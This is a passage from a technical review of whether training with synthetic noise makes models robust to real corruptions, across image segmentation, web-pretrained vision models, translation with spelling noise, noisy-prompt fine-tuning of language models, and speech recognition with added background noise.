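Simulated corruptions might still be a good way to compare finished models, even if training on them has uneven effects. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines this for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of ordinary street scenes. The researchers compared their scores on simulated corruptions of medium severity with their scores on ACDC, which contains real scenes in conditions such as fog, snow and darkness. They found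 a very strong positive correlation and conclude that there is no need to go out and collect real pictures. (*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the same analysis in almost the same words, so it isn't independent support.)

That conclusion goes too far, because the researchers correlated the models' raw scores, and a model that segments clear streets well will tend to do better in both real and simulated fog. Effective robustness is designed to remove this common cause. ACDC's conditions are also among those the corruptions were designed to imitate. The correlation supports using simulated fog and snow to rank segmentation models for bad weather, but it doesn't show that training a model on simulated fog would make it perform better in real fog.

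### Models pretrained on the web

The hundreds of millions of web images used to pretrain a model already include noise, blur and compression (see the first section). Li and colleagues tested 58 models on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C and on LAION-C, their set of deliberately bizarre distortions. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C was close to 60% or higher, and the stronger models scored similarly. On LAION-C, accuracy was much lower and varied far more between models.

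The best models still matched or outperformed the best of 19 human observers on LAION-C, whereas people had outperformed the networks of 2018 on nearly every distortion. Li and colleagues designed the distortions to be absent from the models' training data, so large models can evidently handle some unfamiliar distortions. Many of the large models had been fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet images after their web pretraining. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general vision-language models since replaced by newer ones, were tested without such fine-tuning on a subset of the images and did poorly.

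Pretraining and augmentation seem to help with different things. Hendrycks and colleagues compared them on the same architecture, ResNeXt-101. For pretraining, they used a version trained on about a billion Instagram pictures and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| ResNeXt-101 | mCE, ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-R (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7 | 57.5 | 10.2 |
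| Instagram pretraining | 51.7 | 24.2 | 45.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 47.9 | 11.5 |

Augmentation does better on simulated corruptions, but pretraining does much better on both sets of real images. Its lead on ImageNet-R may be inflated because Instagram is full of drawings and other renditions, so the pretrained model may have already seen images like these. ImageNet-A also inflates the lead. According to Taori and colleagues, once a model is more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Even so, augmentation hardly improved accuracy on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues report no results for a model that combines the two methods, which are the results a developer would most want.

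More data doesn't always make a model more robust either. In Taori and colleagues' comparison, several Instagram models had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had −0.2. Web pretraining looks better on real-camera pictures. OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned web pictures, and DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected ones, scored at least 20 points above the ordinary ResNet-50 over the average settings. Part of that lead reflects higher accuracy on clean pictures. Compared with their own clean accuracy, OpenCLIP lost 23 points, DINOv2 20, the augmented ResNet-50 26 and the ordinary one 36. The augmented ResNet-50 therefore lost only 3 points more than OpenCLIP, which had far more training data.

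None of these comparisons adds a noise mixture to a web-pretrained model, so they can't show whether doing so would help. There is less evidence from fine-tuning, and it comes from smaller models. The interleaved Gaussian noise of Wiemann and colleagues helped a pretrained vision transformer a little on ImageNet-R, but not once the fine-tuning included AugMix. This suggests that noise is somewhat useful after pretraining, mainly as a lightweight substitute for broader augmentation.

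For a model pretrained on the web, a fair test would compare the original model with two copies fine-tuned for the same number of steps, one on clean images and one on the noise mixture. Without the copy trained on clean images, a researcher could mistake the effect of fine-tuning for the effect of noise. ImageNet-C would be a poor test set because the model has probably already been trained on images with its corruptions. Testing on images from the camera the product will use would show directly whether the noise training helps that product.

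## Does the same pattern hold for text and speech?

The pattern largely holds for text and speech. Translation models trained on scrambled words gained nothing against keyboard typos, and speech recognisers trained with engine noise and gunshots gained less against unfamiliar sounds than against those they had heard. The main difference is in large language models, where training on noisy prompts has little effect beyond ordinary fine-tuning.

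### Spelling noise in translation

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained networks to translate French, German and Czech talks into English. Their main network builds each word from its letters with a convolution, much as an image network builds shapes from pixels. They altered the source text in five ways:

- swap: two neighbouring letters inside a word trade places
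- middle scramble: all letters except the first and last go into random order
- full scramble: all letters go into random order
- typo: a neighbouring key replaces one letter
- human errors: a misspelling collected from Wikipedia edits or learners' essays replaces the word, wherever the collection has one (about 40 to 50% of words)

The training sets contained no separate clean sentences, and the noise stayed the same throughout training. The table gives results for French in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

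| Training text (BLEU) | Clean | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble | Typo | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swap | 39.0 | 42.6 | 33.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Middle scramble | 42.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 18.2 |
| Full scramble | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.1 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Typo | 38.5 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
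| Full scramble and typo | 39.2 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
| Full scramble, typo and human errors | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.7 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on full scrambles also gives robustness to milder ones, as expected, since a swap is one of the orders a full scramble can produce. Robustness does not transfer between scrambles and typos, and training on scrambles even makes typos harder to translate. Geirhos and colleagues' image networks similarly failed on a second kind of pixel noise after training on the first. A model trained on a mixture of noise types handles all of them, but does slightly worse on each than a model trained on that type alone.

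The network's weights suggest a reason. After training on full scrambles, its filters give nearly equal weight to successive letters, so they average the letters and ignore their order. This handles scrambling but can't remove a wrong letter. Averaging neighbouring pixels similarly helps against Gaussian noise in images.

None of the synthetic noises helped much with human errors. Training on the best mixture, full scrambles and typos, gained 1.3 points in French and 1.6 in German, and no synthetic noise helped in Czech. Training on human errors gained 18.6 points in French and 20.6 in German. The synthetic mixture's transfer score T, from the section on system noise, is therefore only 0.07 to 0.08.

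Training on human errors gives an inflated score, however, because the training and test errors came from the same collection, so the network could learn many misspellings as if they were vocabulary. The network also did worse on clean French than on misspelled French. The program had replaced every word for which it had an error, so those words never appeared correctly spelled in training.

### Random deletions and real misspellings

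Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached the opposite conclusion on the same collection of talks. They left 60% of words clean and altered the rest in equal parts by deleting, inserting, substituting or swapping a letter. They drew new noise each time a sentence was used. They tested on the same kinds of collected human errors, which never appeared in training.

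| Source language (BLEU, before → after noise training) | Clean | A quarter of possible errors | All possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 34.2 → 33.5 | 27.9 → 31.3 | 12.5 → 23.3 |
| French | 39.6 → 39.9 | 30.5 → 34.1 | 11.5 → 19.4 |
| Czech | 27.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.9 | 16.6 → 18.9 |

When all possible errors were inserted, noise training recovered half of the lost score in German and about a fifth in Czech. That test is extreme, since 39% of German words and 54% of French ones are misspelled. When only 2 to 3% of words had errors, noise training changed the score by −0.1 to +1.2 points.

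The two experiments differ in the types of noise, the share of clean text, whether the noise changes during training, and the network, with the later one using a transformer. Karpukhin and colleagues credit deletion and insertion for the larger gain, because these change a word's length and the distances between its letters. All four of Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noises keep the length fixed. An experiment on German supports this explanation. When deletion is left out of the noise mixture, the gain falls from 10.9 to 2.5 points, not far above the earlier study's 1.6, even though most of the text is still clean and the noise still changes. Neither group tested the other differences separately.

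Deletion probably works because it resembles some of the errors in the test. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors and found that 32% were missing letters, much like the deletions in the later training mixture, and 34% came from the way words sound, such as a final "d" written for "t". The noise types also work better in combination. Substitution on its own slightly lowers the score, but removing it from the mixture lowers the score by 3.1 points. Part of this may be due to the amount of noise, since the mixture alters 40% of words and a single type alters only 10%.

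On Reddit posts, the noise training had no clear effect. It lowered the English-to-French translation score by 0.5 points and raised the French-to-English score by the same amount. These posts differ from ordinary text mainly in slang, abbreviations, emoticons and borrowed words, which deleting random letters does not imitate. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports that training with noise designed to resemble social media text recovered part of the lost quality. This fits the explanation from the image experiments that noise training helps more when the noise is similar to the corruption in the test data.

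### Language models fine-tuned on noisy prompts

The analog-chip training described earlier disturbs a language model's computation. The experiments here disturb the prompt and leave the computation alone.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Self-Robust LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on instructions with misspellings, replaced words, random strings or irrelevant sentences. They tested the models on five language tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The last column of the table shows results with their own training objective added, which rewards similar predictions for the clean and noisy versions of a prompt and different predictions for an unrelated prompt. Each cell gives accuracy on clean prompts, then average accuracy across the four types of noise.

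| Model (accuracy in %, clean / noisy) | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning on noisy prompts | With the new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 55.1 / 44.5 | 57.3 / 54.1 | 67.0 / 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3 / 71.5 | 77.9 / 76.6 | 83.9 / 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.2 / 79.5 | 84.2 / 84.0 | 85.4 / 84.9 |

All four noises were also in the training data, so these gains, though they look large, don't show how well the model handles unseen noise. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on clean prompts. Some of the improvement may come from practice on the tasks, since at least one of the five tasks was in the training data.

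*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) included that control. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models on 122,806 instructions, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% were noisy. The noise deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words. The models were then tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When every test instruction was perturbed, models trained only on noisy instructions scored 0.1 to 1.4 points higher than those trained only on clean ones. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most, rising from 71.4 to 72.8%, and its accuracy on clean instructions also rose, from 78.1 to 78.6%. Again, the test used the same types of noise as the training, so training on noise helped little even against noise the models had seen.

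The gain was larger on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, but only relative to clean fine-tuning. With every instruction perturbed, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.9% before any fine-tuning, 50.6% after clean fine-tuning, and 54.8% after fine-tuning with half of the instructions noisy. The noise prevented the damage from clean fine-tuning but did not make the model more robust than it was at the start. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that instruction tuning can make a model more vulnerable to typos while improving its results on clean text.

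The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are best ignored. Before fine-tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B is 79.9% accurate on clean instructions, 12.5% when a quarter of them are noisy, and 42.7% when all are. Accuracy shouldn't rise with more noise. The scoring program seems to have counted every unperturbed problem in the mixed tests as wrong, because dividing each score by the share of noisy instructions gives a fairly steady 43 to 50%.

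Few recent experiments leave noise types out of training. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, come closer than most. They fine-tuned code-writing models with one to seven billion parameters, including StarCoder and CodeLlama, on nine kinds of altered task description. They also tested models trained on one kind on the others at the same level, such as testing a model trained on random typos on swapped letters and changed capitals. These are second-degree tests on the report's scale.

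Their main measure is relative degradation, the share of its clean score that a model loses under noise. A model that solves 40% of problems from clean descriptions and 36% from noisy ones has a relative degradation of 10%. Training on altered descriptions usually lowered this measure by about 4 to 6%, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about 1 to 3%, compared with clean fine-tuning. These figures combine seen and unseen types of noise, so the gain on unseen types alone may be smaller. The single-noise models weren't tested across levels, for instance on synonyms after training on typos.

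Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, give a reason to expect little transfer between levels. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Deleting a word removes its tokens and leaves the rest alone, but changing one letter can split a familiar word into several unrelated pieces. Tokenizers, the programs that do the splitting, differ between models, and so does the damage. For sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, the quality that remains after altering a fraction ε of the letters or words is roughly

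quality(ε) / quality(0) ≈ e^(−kε)

Across nine such models, k ranges from 1.41 to 1.57 for deleted words and from 5.68 to 8.70 for altered letters. At ε = 0.1, the models keep about 86% of their quality when words are deleted and 42 to 57% when letters are altered. This gap exaggerates the difference in harm, because altering a tenth of all letters changes about 41% of five-letter words. Deleting 41% of words would leave about 54% of the quality, so the damage per affected word is similar. The wide spread between models under letter noise is better evidence that the tokenizer matters.

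Tao and colleagues report that training on text with noisy words or letters makes a model robust to noise at that same level. They found that accuracy on noisy text rose by up to 19%, with no loss on clean text. A developer who expects both typos and missing words should therefore train on both.

### Background noise and echo in speech

Speech researchers have a standard form of noise-mixture training, called multi-condition training. It alters a clean recording x in two steps:

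y = h ∗ x + a · n

Here h is a room impulse response, which describes how a single click echoes in a particular room. The operation ∗ (convolution) adds a delayed, weaker copy of the speech for every echo. The second term adds a background recording n, scaled by a to set its loudness. The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB), compares the power of the speech with that of the noise. At 0 dB they have equal power, and at 20 dB the speech has 100 times as much. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) draws a random simulated room and adds noise at 0 to 15 dB, music at 5 to 15 dB, or other voices at 13 to 20 dB.

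In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, Baranger and Maison (2025) tested whether training with added noise helps models handle background sounds left out of training. They trained 40 networks of five architectures to recognise 35 spoken commands. The noisy training sets mixed every command with vehicle and motor sounds, with explosions and gunshots, or with both, at −5 to 25 dB. The noisy tests, all at 5 dB, used the training sounds, new recordings of the same kinds, or MUSAN, a public collection of music, speech and noise. The table gives the best results for each kind of training. Its last column uses commands from Common Voice, a separate collection with unfamiliar speakers.

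| Training (error in %) | Clean | Training sounds | New, same kinds | MUSAN | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.7 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.8 |
| Noisy speech | 2.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Noisy speech, HuBERT features | 1.5 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 2.0 |

Noise training cuts the error on the training sounds by 8.4 points and on MUSAN by 6.4, so about three-quarters of the gain carries over. The average over all 40 networks is much less favourable. Baranger and Maison report the sum of the changes in clean and noisy accuracy. For the combined noises, this sum is 0.16 on the training sounds and 0.01 on MUSAN. The change in clean accuracy is the same in both cases, so the average gain in noisy accuracy is 15 points smaller on MUSAN.

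They conclude that combining both kinds of noise is better than using either alone. That holds for their robustness score on most noisy tests, but the score measures only the gap between clean and noisy accuracy, so it can improve when clean accuracy falls. By the sum of the two accuracies, vehicle and motor noise alone does better than the combination on all five altered or unfamiliar test sets. Adding gunshots may have made the training too noisy, since both sounds then played at once. SpecAugment, which hides parts of the recording's spectrum and changes its speed, is the only augmentation with a positive sum on all five. Its sum on MUSAN is 0.03, which is higher than that of the combined noises but lower than that of vehicle and motor noise alone. SpecAugment's consistency across the test sets resembles that of AugMix, whose varied alterations also carry over more reliably than plain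 noise.

For unfamiliar speakers, noise training almost doubled the best error, from 2.8% to 5.4%. Replacing the usual sound features with those of HuBERT, a network pretrained on speech, lowered the error to 2.0%. The table has no HuBERT model trained on clean speech, so this improvement may come entirely from the pretrained features.

*An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR* (2025) also reports small gains on real recordings. It trained speech recognisers partly on artificial speech. Adding noise with a probability of 25% lowered the word error rate on Common Voice by a relative 5%, equivalent to a fall from 20% to 19%. Adding echo helped further for speech generated from text, but not for speech converted from one person's voice to another's.

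### How far the image results carry over

The similarity account holds up well in text and speech, where training on noise helps mainly against similar noise. Training on scrambled text doesn't prepare a network for typos, but training on text with deleted letters does prepare it for letters that people leave out. Training on engine noise helps more with noise from other engines than with music. Training on noise also fails when the inputs differ in some way other than noise, such as Reddit slang, an unfamiliar speaker or a French shopfront.

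Neither the frequency explanation nor Gaussian noise has an obvious counterpart in text. Rusak and colleagues improved an image network's performance on blur and compression by training it with one well-tuned noise, partly because a small change to every pixel is still a small change to the input. A letter can't change by a small amount, and altering one may replace several tokens. In translation, no single spelling noise tested helped as broadly.

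The pretraining text of large language models presumably already contains many misspellings, much as web image collections contain blur and compression. This may be why noisy instructions added so little in the experiment with a clean control.
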